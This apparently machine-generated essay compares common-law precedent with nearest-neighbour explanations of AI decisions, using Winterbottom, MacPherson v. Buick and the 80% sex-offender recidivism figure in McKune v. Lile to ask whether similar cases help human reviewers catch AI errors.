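# Court Precedents and Nearest-Neighbour Explanations of AI Decisions: Do Similar Cases Help Reviewers Catch Errors?

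## Precedents, nearest neighbours and what it means to catch an error

An example-based explanation explains the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system by showing similar cases, usually from its training data. Suppose a bank's software recommends refusing a loan. The loan officer who has to sign off on the refusal sees two earlier applicants who resemble the new one, and what happened to their loans, and can use the comparison to judge whether the recommendation is sound. Courts in England, the United States and other common-law countries have worked with similar cases for centuries. A lawyer cites an earlier decision, and the judge has to decide whether it settles the new dispute. *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) takes the parallel literally, treating each row of a training set as the facts of a legal case and its label as the verdict.

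Experiments can test whether such examples help a reviewer notice that the AI is wrong. Interpreting the results takes some knowledge of how a court uses a similar case, how a computer finds one, and how to count the errors a reviewer catches.

### Precedent

A precedent is an earlier court decision that later courts must follow or distinguish. Most judgments never become one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, the parties in most cases disagree only about what happened, and the court decides whose version to believe. A precedent arises when they disagree about the law and the court settles the point. The encyclopedia's running example is a trustee who transfers trust property to someone else. The court orders the recipient to return it because it was trust property, the transfer breached the trust and she paid nothing for it.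 Those facts form the ratio decidendi, the ground on which the court decided the case. The ratio binds later courts, but the judge's other remarks (obiter dicta) do not. Judges rarely label the ratio, so later readers have to extract it from the judgment as a whole.

Whether a precedent binds a court depends on the rank of the court that set it. The UK Supreme Court's *Willers v Joyce and another (2)* (2016) explains the English rules. On points of law, the Court of Appeal must follow the Supreme Court, High Court judges must follow both of those courts, and circuit judges must follow all three. Since 1966 the top court has treated its own earlier decisions as "normally binding" but departs from them when that seems right. Writing for a US federal appeals court in *Hart v. Massanari*, Judge Alex Kozinski (2001) pointed out that no trial court decision is binding precedent in the United States,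 and that almost four-fifths of the decisions federal appeals courts reached on the merits at that time were not binding either.

Kozinski also showed that the strict version is recent. Eighteenth-century judges treated an earlier opinion as evidence of what the law was, and a later judge could conclude that the earlier one had misread it. The idea that a single decision settles a point for every court at the same level and below became accepted only over the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

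A later court can follow a precedent, distinguish it or, if it ranks high enough, overrule it. One American precedent has been treated in all three ways. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress could protect members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a business regulator, from dismissal without cause. The Court had already confirmed the president's power to dismiss a postmaster, and executive officers generally, in *Myers v. United States* (1926), but it distinguished *Myers*, which means it declined to follow that decision because the new case differed in a relevant way. The postmaster was an executive officer, whereas the commissioners' work was, as the Court then saw it, "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative".

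The U.S. Supreme Court later treated *Humphrey's Executor* the same way. The president could dismiss the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", the same words that protected the FTC's members. An appeals court thought that *Humphrey's Executor* settled the matter. In *Seila Law LLC v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the Supreme Court left the precedent standing but declined to extend it to the Bureau, because the Bureau had a single director where the FTC had a politically balanced board, and because that director held significant executive power, including the power to seek heavy penalties in federal court.

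Then in 2025 President Trump dismissed an FTC commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, without giving a cause that the statute recognised. The lower courts followed *Humphrey's Executor*. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) recounts that the appeals court saw no likelihood that the government would succeed against "controlling and directly on point" precedent, even though the Supreme Court had already hinted at doubts about that precedent in a related case. Only the Supreme Court could overrule the precedent, ending its binding force, and it did so by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026. In explaining why, the majority discussed the quality of the precedent's reasoning, its fit with other cases, the workability of its rule and the interests of those who had relied on it.

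The Congressional Research Service notes that on the same day, the Court upheld protection from dismissal for governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, citing its "distinct historical tradition". The two agencies have similar statutory protections, so a clerk matching the wording of statutes would have grouped the cases together, but the Court decided them in opposite ways. It had to name the difference it relied on, and the dissenters in *Slaughter* could attack that reason in public.

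### Finding the nearest neighbour

A nearest-neighbour classifier uses stored cases whose outcomes, or labels, are known. Its designer describes each case with numbers and chooses a distance, which is a formula for how far apart two cases are. When a new case (the focus case) arrives, the program computes its distance to every stored case, finds the *k* closest and returns the label that most of them have. With *k* = 1, it returns the label of the closest case.

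A small example, adapted from a table by van Woerkom and colleagues, has six people, each with an age, a number of prior offences and a label of high or low risk of reoffending. The focus case is a 45-year-old with 7 priors. The usual measure of similarity between cases is Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance on a chart with age on one axis and priors on the other. It equals the square root of the sum of the squared differences in age and priors.

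| Age | Priors | Risk label | Distance with age in years | Distance with age in decades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | low | 16.2 | 6.2 |
| 35 | 5 | low | 10.2 | 2.2 |
| 45 | 4 | low | **3.0** | 3.0 |
| 30 | 2 | high | 15.8 | 5.2 |
| 35 | 7 | high | 10.0 | **1.0** |
| 40 | 3 | high | 6.4 | 4.0 |

When age is measured in years, the nearest case is the other 45-year-old, who has 4 priors and a low-risk label, so the prediction is low. Measuring age in decades instead shrinks the age gap with the 35-year-old, who has 7 priors, from 10 to 1. That person becomes the nearest case, and the prediction changes to high. A reviewer would see a different prediction and a different person offered in support of it, even though nobody's age or record has changed.

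Taking more neighbours does not fix this. With *k* = 3 and age in years, the three closest are the 45-year-old (low), the 40-year-old (high) and the 35-year-old with 7 priors (high), so the majority is high. With age in decades, the three closest are the 35-year-old with 7 priors (high), the 35-year-old with 5 (low) and the 45-year-old (low), so the majority is low. Both answers are the opposite of those with *k* = 1.

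The unit of age matters because it determines how many years count as much as one offence. For *k* = 1, the prediction switches when ten years of age count as much as three offences. A common solution is to divide each feature by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread. In this file, that makes the 45-year-old nearest again and returns the prediction to low risk. But adding one more person, a 70-year-old with 4 priors, increases the spread of ages so much that the 35-year-old with 7 priors is nearest again, whatever the new person's label. Standardising makes the relative weight of age and record depend on who happens to be in the file, which has little to do with how much each should matter to a judgment of risk.

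Categories such as occupation raise the same difficulty. A common way to turn them into numbers is to give each occupation its own column, with a 1 in the column for the person's occupation and a 0 in the others. Any two different occupations are then about 1.4 apart. If age stays in years, a surgeon and a truck driver of the same age are closer than two surgeons whose ages differ by two years.

Courts also have to decide which similarities count, but they have to argue about it, and the loser can appeal. In the classifier, the distance formula determines which similarities count, and a reviewer who sees only the retrieved case cannot see that formula. Each stored case has a label but no counterpart to a ratio, because nothing records why it got that label. The stored cases also have no ranks, and a wrongly labelled case keeps its vote until somebody corrects it. At best, a neighbour is evidence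 about the right answer, which is the standing Kozinski ascribed to opinions in the eighteenth century.

A court may find that no precedent governs the dispute before it, but a nearest-neighbour procedure always finds a neighbour unless its designer adds a cut-off. Van Woerkom and colleagues list the 45-year-old with 7 priors as undecided because none of the six precedents settles the case under their a fortiori rule, which says that a case at least as strong for an outcome as a precedent must come out the same way. Given a 90-year-old with 30 priors, and with age measured in years, the nearest-neighbour procedure would return the 45-year-old with 4 priors, at a distance of 52, and predict low risk.

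### Neighbours that decide and neighbours found afterwards

So far the neighbours have produced the prediction, but in much of the research on explanations another model makes it. A separate program then searches the training data for similar cases to show beside the prediction. Researchers call this a post hoc explanation.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) used this approach in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. Their AI was a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. One version predicted from a personal profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and another predicted a person's profession from an online biography. For each focus case, the researchers retrieved the two training cases at the smallest Euclidean distance. The forest did not retrieve these cases to make its prediction. It was right on 80.8%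 of incomes and 75.4% of professions, while copying the nearest neighbour's true label would have been right on 63% and 60%. If both income figures describe the same set of profiles, the forest's output and the neighbour's label must differ on at least about 18% of them.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the output. For a classifier with *k* = 1, the nearest case is a highly faithful explanation because, together with the distance formula, it is the whole reason for the prediction. Faithfulness drops when the display leaves something out. In the example with *k* = 3 and age in years, the prediction is high, but the closest person has a low-risk label, so a screen with room for one example would show a case that the other two outvoted. Chen and colleagues' neighbours come from the forest's training data, but they are an even less faithful account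 of how the forest works.

Faithful examples are not always the best at exposing errors. With *k* = 1, the retrieved case's label always matches the prediction because the model copies its prediction from that case. To catch an error, the reviewer has to notice that the retrieved person is a poor match. Neighbours found after the prediction can have outcomes that differ from it. If the forest predicts a high income and both neighbours earned little, the reviewer has a reason to look again, even though the neighbours are not reliable evidence of how the forest works. This depends on the screen showing the neighbours' true outcomes. Some displays show the model's predictions for them instead, and a model that makes the same mistake on the case and both neighbours will then look consistent.

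### Counting the errors a reviewer catches

Chen and colleagues describe the goal as appropriate reliance, in which a person accepts the AI's output where it is probably right and overrides it where it is probably wrong. Overreliance is accepting an output that is wrong. Measuring either requires both the share of right outputs and the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer accepts.

In a hypothetical set of 100 yes-or-no decisions, the AI gets 80 right. A reviewer accepts 76 of the 80 right outputs (95%) and 12 of the 20 wrong ones (60%). Because there are only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong output means giving the right one, so the reviewer ends with 76 + 8 = 84 correct decisions. The net gain over the AI is only 4, although the reviewer caught 8 errors, because the reviewer also rejected 4 right outputs.

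The total of 84 doesn't show which kinds of mistakes a reviewer makes. A second reviewer who accepts 70 of the right outputs and only 6 of the wrong ones also makes 84 correct decisions, catching 14 errors but rejecting 10 good answers. If a missed error means a wrongful detention and a rejected good answer means an hour of extra paperwork, the second reviewer is much better. An explanation that makes people more suspicious of everything will lower the acceptance rates for both right and wrong outputs. When the AI is right four times in five, each percentage-point drop in acceptance of right outputs offsets a four-point drop in acceptance of wrong ones in the total.

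The mix of cases also affects the reviewer's overall accuracy. To see more of how people handle errors, Chen and colleagues gave each participant 10 cases that the AI had got right and 6 that it had got wrong, so the AI's accuracy in the study was 62.5%. On that mix, the first reviewer, with the same rates of 95% and 60%, would score about 74%, a gain of nearly 12 points over the AI, compared with 4 on the original mix. The gain is larger because there are more mistakes to find, not because the reviewer is more skilled. Rejecting the AI's answer also doesn't always lead to the right one. The profession task had five options, so someone who rightly doubts "teacher" can still choose a wrong answer from the other four.

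A person and an AI working together should outperform both the person alone and the AI alone, which researchers call complementary performance. If the first reviewer would have got 88 of the 100 decisions right unaided, then getting 84 right with the AI and its examples is worse. Testing for complementary performance therefore requires measuring how well people do without the AI. Chen and colleagues did this by having every participant first decide all 16 cases unassisted. When two reviewers accept the same wrong output, this baseline also helps distinguish one who had already reached that wrong answer from one who had the right answer and gave it up.

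## Distinguishing a precedent: from stagecoaches to MacPherson v. Buick

For much of the nineteenth century, people hurt by a carelessly made product could usually sue its maker only if they had bought it from him. In 1916 New York's highest court allowed a car owner to sue a manufacturer he had never dealt with, but it did not openly overrule any of its own decisions. The American legal scholar Edward Levi made the cases behind that judgment the standard example of distinguishing in *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949), and many writers have retold them since, including Lester Hunt in *Reason and Precedent in the Law*. The judges disagreed about whether the resemblance between two of the products, a mail coach and a car, mattered.

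### The coach and the poison

Wright had a contract with Britain's Postmaster-General to supply and maintain a mail coach for the road from Hartford, in Cheshire, to Holyhead. Other contractors supplied the horses and coachmen, and they hired Winterbottom to drive. He claimed that the coach broke down in August 1840 because of hidden defects, and that the fall from his seat lamed him for life. He sued Wright, with whom he had no contract.

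In *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), Winterbottom's lawyer relied on *Levy v. Langridge*, in which a father bought a gun for his son to use and it injured the son. The seller was liable to the son even though he had dealt only with the father. The lawyer argued that a coach was also dangerous if badly built, and that a coachman was bound to drive it. All four judges in the Court of Exchequer found for Wright, but they did not all distinguish the gun case in the same way. Lord Abinger thought that the son was "really and substantially the party contracting". Baron Alderson pointed out that the gun seller had knowingly lied about the gun, whereas nobody accused Wright of fraud.

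Abinger feared that if the driver could sue, so could every passenger and any passer-by hurt when the coach overturned. He also treated the lack of any similar successful claim as strong evidence against this one. Baron Rolfe reasoned that Wright's duty to keep the coach safe came only from his contract, so he owed it to the Postmaster-General and not to the driver. A New York judge later picked out this reasoning as the best statement of the decision. Under the resulting rule, which lawyers call privity of contract, someone outside a contract cannot sue one of the parties for performing it carelessly. The judges left open claims based on fraud, public duties and public nuisances.

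Ten years later the rule came up in New York. Winchester, a dealer in medicinal extracts, had sent out a jar of belladonna, a deadly poison, labelled as dandelion, a harmless remedy. The jar went through two druggists before Mary Ann Thomas's husband bought some for her, and for a short time her life seemed to be in great danger. Winchester's lawyers objected that he had no connection with her.

English judgments did not bind the New York court, but Chief Judge Ruggles, in *Thomas v. Winchester* (1852), accepted *Winterbottom* and added his own illustrations. He wrote that a man who builds a wagon carelessly is not liable to someone who later hires it and is hurt when it overturns, nor is a smith liable to a person who hires a badly shod horse. Ruggles distinguished the case before him by its degree of danger. Death or serious injury was "the natural and almost inevitable consequence" of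 the false label, and because Winchester had sold the jar to a dealer, the victim was likely to be some remote customer. Under the resulting rule, a seller whose carelessness puts human life in imminent danger owes a duty to the people endangered, even if they have no contract with the seller.

### The cases between

For the next sixty years, New York's judges argued about which products were enough like the poison. *Loop v. Litchfield* (1870) concerned a balance wheel for a circular saw. According to Judge Hunt's opinion, the makers had pointed out the wheel's defects to the buyer, who wanted something cheap. The buyer used it for five years before it passed to someone else. It then broke and killed a man, whose family relied on *Thomas*. The court rejected the comparison, saying that poison, gunpowder, a spring gun and a loaded rifle were dangerous things and that a balance wheel was not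 in that class. In *Losee v. Clute*, where the buyer had tested a steam boiler himself, its maker also escaped liability to a stranger after it exploded.

In *Devlin v. Smith* (1882), a contractor called Stevenson had built a ninety-foot scaffold so that a painter's workmen could paint the inside of a dome, and one of them fell from it and died. Judge Rapallo started from the general rule that a builder is liable only to the person he contracted with, but applied *Thomas*, the poison case, because a careless mistake in a scaffold that high would endanger the people it was for. The court described *Thomas* as resting on a duty "which the law imposes on every one", with no need for a contract. The same court later held sellers liable for an exploding bottle of aerated water and an exploding restaurant coffee urn.

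The court grouped the coffee urn with the jar of belladonna because a careless manufacturer of either was likely to injure other people. In appearance and everyday use, the urn is closer to the boiler, whose maker had won.

### The car

The Buick Motor Company sold a car to a dealer, who resold it to Donald MacPherson. While he was in it, the wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled and the car collapsed, throwing him out. Buick had bought the wheel from another firm and had not inspected it, although there was evidence that a reasonable inspection would have revealed the bad wood. Buick argued that the exception in *Thomas* covered only things whose normal function is to injure or destroy, such as poisons, explosives and weapons.

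In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.*, Judge Cardozo (1916) answered that the scaffold and coffee urn cases had already extended the law beyond products meant to destroy. Scaffolds and urns become dangerous if they are badly made. He drew a broader rule from the cases, under which a manufacturer must take care, whatever its contracts, if the product is reasonably certain to endanger life and limb when negligently made, and if the manufacturer knows that people other than the buyer will use it without testing it again. Buick had designed the car to go fifty miles an hour, so a weak wheel was almost certain to hurt someone. Buick also knew that people other than the buyer would use the car, since it had three seats and the buyer was a dealer. Cardozo remarked that, on Buick's argument, the company had a legal duty to protect only the dealer, the one person who would almost certainly not use the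 car.

Cardozo also had to distinguish the decisions that had gone the other way. He reasoned that the balance wheel could hardly have been an imminent danger, since it had lasted five years, and that the buyer had accepted the risk. He confined the boiler case to its "special facts". He distinguished *Winterbottom* on the grounds that Wright had not manufactured the coach and the driver had based his claim on the contract. Cardozo mistakenly described the driver as a passenger, but this did not affect the argument. He added that precedents from the days of stage coaches "do not fit the conditions of travel to-day".

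Chief Judge Willard Bartlett dissented. He pointed out that MacPherson's car had been moving at only eight miles an hour. At that speed, a weak wheel on a horse-drawn carriage would have been just as dangerous, and the courts had always held that a carriage maker owed nothing to strangers. Ruggles had said the same about a wagon in the case Cardozo relied on. This is a better argument than observing that coaches and cars are both vehicles, because Bartlett compared the danger at the moment of the accident. Cardozo, however, considered the danger Buick should have foreseen when it put the car on the market.

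The case with the most similar facts was *Cadillac Motor Car Co. v. Johnson*, decided a year earlier. A man who had bought a car from a dealer sued the manufacturer for failing to notice a defective wheel, and a federal appeals court rejected his claim. The decision didn't bind New York's court. Cardozo acknowledged it but declined to follow it, and relied most heavily on a precedent about a scaffold. Someone who had predicted the result in *MacPherson* from either *Cadillac* or the mail coach case would therefore have been wrong.

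*One Step Forward Two Steps Back* (2026), a law review article on the case, quotes a torts textbook that credits Cardozo with having "substantially abolished the privity rule for negligence cases". That is a large change for a judge who presented himself as following precedent. Bartlett thought the court could reach this result only by overruling what it had often said.

### The limits on distinguishing

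A court that may ignore a precedent whenever it finds a difference is hardly bound by it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishing therefore has two formal limits. The later court must keep the conditions of the earlier ruling, though it may add others, and the new ruling must still support the earlier result. In the encyclopedia's example, the recipient of a gift of trust property had to give it back. A later court could let a different recipient keep such a gift because she had relied on it, for instance by using it as security for a loan. This adds a condition to the earlier ruling, that the recipient has not relied on the gift, but the first recipient would still have to return the property. Even a court that has no power to overrule a precedent may distinguish it in this way.

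These limits are known as the Raz/Simpson conditions, after the legal theorists Joseph Raz and A. W. B. Simpson. *The Logic of Precedent*, by the philosopher John Horty (2025), illustrates them with a household. Jo and Jack have agreed to treat each other's decisions about their children as precedents. Emma, who is nine, has done her chores and homework but hasn't finished her dinner. Jo lets her stay up and watch television, giving her age as the reason, which sets the rule that children aged nine or over may stay up. The next night Max, who is twelve, asks Jack for the same. He has done his chores and left his dinner unfinished, like Emma, but he hasn't done his homework.

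Jack wants to refuse. Each of the three rules below would let him do so, but only the one about homework meets both conditions.

| Jack's new rule | Does it only narrow Jo's rule? | Does Emma still get to stay up? | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children of nine or over may stay up, unless their homework is unfinished | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Girls may stay up | No: it also lets in a girl of seven | Yes | No |
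| Children of nine or over may stay up if they have finished dinner | Yes | No | No |

The same test can be applied to the product cases. Under the old rule, a supplier was not liable to people outside the contract. Ruggles narrowed that rule by adding an exception for carelessness that puts life in imminent danger. His wagon illustration kept the result in *Winterbottom* intact, because it implied that a defective coach was not that dangerous. Cardozo's rule is harder to reconcile with that result. A mail coach with hidden defects seems reasonably certain to injure somebody, and the Postmaster-General, who had contracted for it, was not going to drive it. The driver might well have won under Cardozo's rule, unless it matters that Wright had not manufactured the coach. None of the Exchequer judges had relied on that fact, but it allowed Cardozo to leave their result standing. The wagon is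 less of a problem for him than Bartlett thought, because no wagon builder had been a party to *Thomas* and so there was no earlier result about wagons for a new rule to preserve.

### What a precedent binds a court to

Even with the full opinion in front of them, judges can disagree about how much a precedent covers. In *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), a woman sued a ginger-beer manufacturer after falling ill from drinking out of an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it. Lord Buckmaster, dissenting in Britain's highest court, concluded from *Winterbottom*, a case about a coach, that the manufacturer of any article is not liable to a third party. Lord Atkin went back to the driver's written claim to find exactly what the Exchequer judges had decided. The point they decided concerned a duty under Wright's contract with the Postmaster-General, and Atkin read the decision to mean that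 this contract did not bring Wright into a close enough relation with the driver to create a duty of care. The majority held the manufacturer liable.

Legal theorists disagree about what in a precedent binds later courts. Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin think it should be a fixed rule. Once a court lays down a rule, it governs every later case it covers until a court with the authority to do so overrules it. On this view, Max may watch television, and Jack's complaint about homework comes too late. They concede that this leaves no place for distinguishing. Stevens (2018) reports in *Reasoning by Precedent* that they would give up the practice because they think the alternatives cannot show how precedent constrains anyone.

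Levi, Raz and Simpson stay closer to what courts do. For them, a precedent sets a rule that later courts may revise as they apply it, and Raz and Simpson give conditions that limit the revision. The encyclopedia raises two difficulties. First, when a court distinguishes a case, lawyers usually think the earlier ruling was always subject to unstated exceptions, not that the law has changed. Second, it is odd that a lower court can narrow a rule made by a higher court it cannot overrule, and Raz and Simpson's conditions don't explain why the power to do so should have exactly these limits.

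Grant Lamond and Horty offer an explanation in which precedents bind later courts through reasons rather than rules. For Lamond, a court that decides a case has weighed the considerations on each side, and later courts must treat the result as correct. They may reach a different result because of a new consideration, but not because of one the earlier court found to be outweighed. Jo let Emma stay up despite her unfinished dinner, so Jo ranked being nine above not finishing dinner, and Jack can't cite Max's unfinished dinner as a reason to refuse him. Emma had no homework outstanding, so Jo's decision did not settle how much unfinished homework counts.

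In Horty's account, precedents build up a shared ranking of reasons, and a new decision must be consistent with it. His *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015) proves that two apparently different models of precedent are equivalent. In his book, he shows that obeying the Raz/Simpson conditions amounts to respecting the ranking, which gives the conditions a purpose they lacked. Horty also treats the a fortiori rule as a special case of this account.

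Under Lamond's version, a judge who dislikes a precedent can't avoid it by pointing to just any new fact. The fact has to add something to the case against the earlier result. When the earlier case was about jewellery and the new one is about land, for example, the court must still follow the precedent if land raises no special considerations about gifts of trust property. This assumes that judges can make such comparisons reliably, and Alexander doubts that they generally can.

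A fourth group of theorists puts analogy at the centre. Stevens says that these theorists compare the two cases directly, whereas rule theorists extract a rule from the precedent and apply it to the new facts. She counts Lamond and Horty among the rule theorists, although Lamond would object. Cass Sunstein, a leading defender of analogy, grounds it in the principles that explain a body of decisions. He also notes that people are often surer of their judgments about particular cases than of any theory that explains them. Analogies can help even where no precedent applies, but they do not bind judges, who may refuse to extend an old decision if they find its reasoning unpersuasive.

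### Is similarity empty?

A standard objection to analogy is that any two cases are alike in some ways and different in others, so calling them similar is meaningless until someone says which features count. Stevens imagines a cruel parent who rewards one child for cleaning her room and punishes another for doing the same. Accused of inconsistency, the parent replies that one of the children has a missing tooth. Similarities are also easy to find. Frederick Schauer once hoped that socially established categories would settle which ones matter, but he gave up the idea because almost any two objects fall under some category in our language.

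According to the encyclopedia, lawyers always compare cases in relation to a particular issue. A knife is like a gun if the issue is weapons, and like a teaspoon if the issue is cutlery. The comparison also depends on the reason for the earlier decision. Suppose a court has held that a woman's consent to sex is invalid if the man was impersonating her husband. If the reason was that people consent to intimacy with a particular partner, the analogy extends to a man who impersonates her boyfriend. If it was that the deception led her into adultery, the analogy fails, however alike the two deceptions are.

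Scott Brewer goes further and requires an analogy to yield a rule that can be justified. That deals with the objection, but the court then decides the case by the rule and uses the similar case to find that rule. For this reason, Stevens doubts that Brewer's account is really one of analogy. Lloyd Weinreb thinks that lawyers recognise the important similarities through experience. Stevens replies that Weinreb gives no reason to think lawyers' intuitions come only from legal experience, rather than from their politics, biases or moods. Lamond and Horty can say that the earlier court has already done the weighing. But Stevens notes that Horty's formal account begins only after somebody has sorted the facts into reasons for each side. Much of the dispute in *MacPherson* was about that sorting.

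The objection seems right about bare similarity, but it is weaker where the earlier court gave reasons, because those reasons limit which similarities a later court can defensibly rely on. Stevens thinks both the rule account and the analogy account can be repaired. She prefers to keep analogy because comparing two cases directly draws the judge's attention to the best argument for following the precedent and makes the reasons for distinguishing it easier to see. This is partly a psychological claim, and it is close to what designers hope for when they show a reviewer similar cases beside an AI's output.

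### A ground can be disputed

Cardozo read *Devlin* as a case about a thing that was dangerous only when badly made. That reading was specific enough for Bartlett to dispute. He argued from Rapallo's opinion that Rapallo had regarded the scaffold as inherently dangerous, in which case the decision did not support MacPherson's case. Anyone with the opinions can check whose reading was better.

A nearest neighbour comes with a distance instead, such as the 3.0 between the two 45-year-olds in the reoffending example. A reviewer who doubts the match has to work out alone which differences should matter. If the designer discloses the formula, the reviewer can object to its weights, but the program usually applies the same weights to every comparison. Lawyers, by contrast, change what they compare when the issue changes, as with the knife, the gun and the teaspoon.

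Judges do not always reach their decisions for the reasons they state. The American Legal Realists, a school of sceptical lawyers in the early twentieth century, argued that the conventions for reading opinions barely constrain judges, because for every convention that favours one result another favours the opposite. The product cases partly support this view. Abinger and Alderson agreed about the coach but gave different reasons for setting the gun case aside, and Cardozo found a distinction in *Winterbottom* that the judges in that case had not used. But people who had no part in choosing a published ground can still test it on new facts.

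Suppose a program had searched the decided cases for a reviewer of MacPherson's claim and returned *Cadillac v. Johnson*, which also involved a car with a bad wheel, bought from a dealer. The program would have reported a very small distance and the label "not liable". From these alone, the reviewer would have had no sign that the point was in dispute. A reviewer who also read the opinions would have found a dissenting judge arguing that stagecoach rules were out of date for cars.

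## A precedent that misled: the recidivism figure in McKune v. Lile

The judges in *MacPherson* disagreed about how far the earlier decisions reached but did not doubt the facts recorded in them. An opinion can also contain a false statement of fact that later judges repeat without checking, as happened in the United States with a claim about how often sex offenders commit new crimes.

### From a magazine to the Supreme Court

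Robert Lile, imprisoned in Kansas for rape, refused to complete a therapy programme's form that asked for his full sexual history, including any crimes for which the state could still prosecute him. Refusing meant a transfer to a higher-security unit and the loss of privileges such as minimum-wage work. Lile argued that this violated his constitutional right not to incriminate himself, but the U.S. Supreme Court rejected his claim by five votes to four in *McKune v. Lile* (2002). Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four of the five, stressed the danger the programme was meant to reduce. He wrote that estimates of untreated offenders' recidivism rate ran "as high as 80%" and called the risk "frightening and high".

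Ellman and Ellman (2015), in *Frightening and High*, traced the figure to its source. Kennedy cited only a 1988 Justice Department manual for people who treat imprisoned sex offenders. He probably found it in a brief that the Solicitor General filed for the federal government in support of Kansas. The manual's only source was a 1986 article in *Psychology Today*, a magazine for general readers. The article gave the 80% figure without data or a reference. Its lead author, a counsellor who ran a treatment programme in an Oregon prison, used the figure to show how much better the men who completed his programme did. He later wrote that registration laws might do more harm than good.

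A year later, in *Smith v. Doe* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court considered an Alaskan law that put sex offenders on a public register, including people convicted before the law existed. The Constitution forbids retroactive punishment, so the Court had to decide whether registration was a punishment, and it held that it was not. One objection was that the law covered every sex offender, however dangerous. Kennedy, now writing for a majority, answered that Alaska could treat a conviction as evidence of substantial risk, and quoted "frightening and high" from *McKune*. The 80% in *McKune* had been an upper estimate for untreated offenders. Kennedy's opinion in *Smith* left out the number and both qualifications, and applied the adjectives to sex offenders in general.

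The two men challenging Alaska's law did not fit that description well. Both had left prison in 1990, and neither had reoffended in the twelve years since. One had completed a two-year treatment programme. A court had found the other rehabilitated and given him custody of his daughter.

Ellman and Ellman found the phrase in 91 judicial opinions and in briefs from 101 cases. *Dubious Data Belies Supreme Court's Stance on Repeat Sex Offenders*, a 2017 newspaper column, put the number of lower-court opinions at more than 100. Iowa's Supreme Court wrote that "numerous authorities" had acknowledged the risk, but it cited only *Smith*. In Kansas, a 25-year-old man convicted of consensual sex with a 15-year-old girl challenged his lifetime supervision. A psychologist from the state's corrections department had testified that he was unlikely to reoffend, but the Kansas Supreme Court upheld the supervision,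 quoting *Smith* on the risk posed by sex offenders as a group.

Another claim spread in much the same way. The Solicitor General's brief in *Smith* cited a Justice Department publication and described sex offenders as the criminals least likely to be cured and most likely to reoffend. The publication was a collection of conference speeches, and the words came from a Texas politician who had introduced them with "I like to say". They later appeared in the preamble to a California ballot measure that restricted where sex offenders could live, and California's Supreme Court attributed them to a Justice Department report.

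### What the recidivism data showed

A reoffending rate depends on what counts as a new offence. California's prison department found that 92% of registered sex offenders who returned to prison had broken a parole condition, for example by going to a bar, and fewer than 1% had committed a new sex crime. The register exists to warn people about sex crimes, so Ellman and Ellman use the rate of new sex crimes.

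Their main evidence is a 2014 analysis by Karl Hanson and colleagues, who combined 21 studies covering 7,740 offenders, followed for 8.2 years on average. Hanson's team sorted the offenders into three groups using a standard risk score. Within five years of release, 2.2% of the low-risk group, 6.7% of the moderate-risk group and nearly 20% of the high-risk group committed another sex offence. Weighting those rates by group size gives an overall rate of about 10%. Even in the high-risk group, the rate after fifteen years was 32%, and nobody who had gone more than sixteen years without a new sex offence committed one later.

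These figures count charges or convictions, so they miss crimes that nobody reported. Most of the studies also came from outside the United States. Unreported crime makes the true rate higher than the recorded one, but that is not evidence for the 80% figure.

*McKune* also made a more defensible claim, repeated in *Smith*, that released sex offenders are much more likely than other offenders to be rearrested for a new rape or sexual assault. The Justice Department's statisticians reported later in 2003 that, within three years of release, police had rearrested 5.3% of sex offenders for a new sex crime, compared with 1.3% of other prisoners. The rate for sex offenders was about four times as high, but nearly 95% of them had no such arrest. In an Ontario study, 3.7% of sex offenders and 3.2% of other offenders committed a sex crime over about four and a half years, a difference that was not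 statistically significant. Justice Samuel Alito nevertheless quoted the *McKune* sentence again in 2017. The Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *Justice Alito’s misleading claim about sex offender rearrests* objects that the sentence gives readers a false picture, because sex offenders have a relatively low rate of repeating their crimes.

*Smith* also cited a study suggesting that child molesters may reoffend as late as twenty years after release. The study followed 115 child molesters from a Massachusetts centre for "sexually dangerous persons", and a court had little reason to treat them as typical of everyone on Alaska's register.

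### The courts that looked again

In 2014 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court struck down a rule that automatically put some juvenile offenders on the register for 25 years. The law presumed that they were likely to reoffend and gave them no real chance to prove otherwise, although only 2–7% of juvenile offenders reoffended. The same opinion described adult offenders as highly likely to reoffend. Ellman and Ellman point out that Hanson's low- and moderate-risk adults, who made up almost three-quarters of his sample, reoffended at rates in the same range. In 2015 California's Supreme Court stopped the state from applying its housing restrictions to every sex offender on parole in San Diego County, though parole officers could still restrict where individual parolees lived.

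The most direct challenge to *Smith* came from the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *John Does v. Richard Snyder* (2016). Michigan had applied a much harsher registration law to people convicted before the legislature passed it. The court held that this was retroactive punishment, and wrote that recent studies cast significant doubt on the "frightening and high" claim. It also cited evidence that public registration might increase reoffending. Hamilton (2017), in *Constitutional Law and the Role of Scientific Evidence*, presents the decision as an example of how courts should use scientific studies. The Supreme Court declined to hear Michigan's appeal.

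Evidence against the claim has not always been enough. In *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. George J. Torsilieri* (Todd, 2024), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court considered whether the state could presume that adult sex offenders pose a high risk. Torsilieri lost because he "failed to meet his burden" of showing that the presumption was unconstitutional (Superior Court of Pennsylvania, 2024). *Com. v. Galant* (Superior Court of Pennsylvania, 2025) explains that a challenger must show a scientific consensus against the presumption. The standard is so demanding because courts presume that a statute is constitutional. But the 80% figure, a similar assumption, had entered the law on the word of one counsellor.

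### An odd case, a missed difference and a copied error

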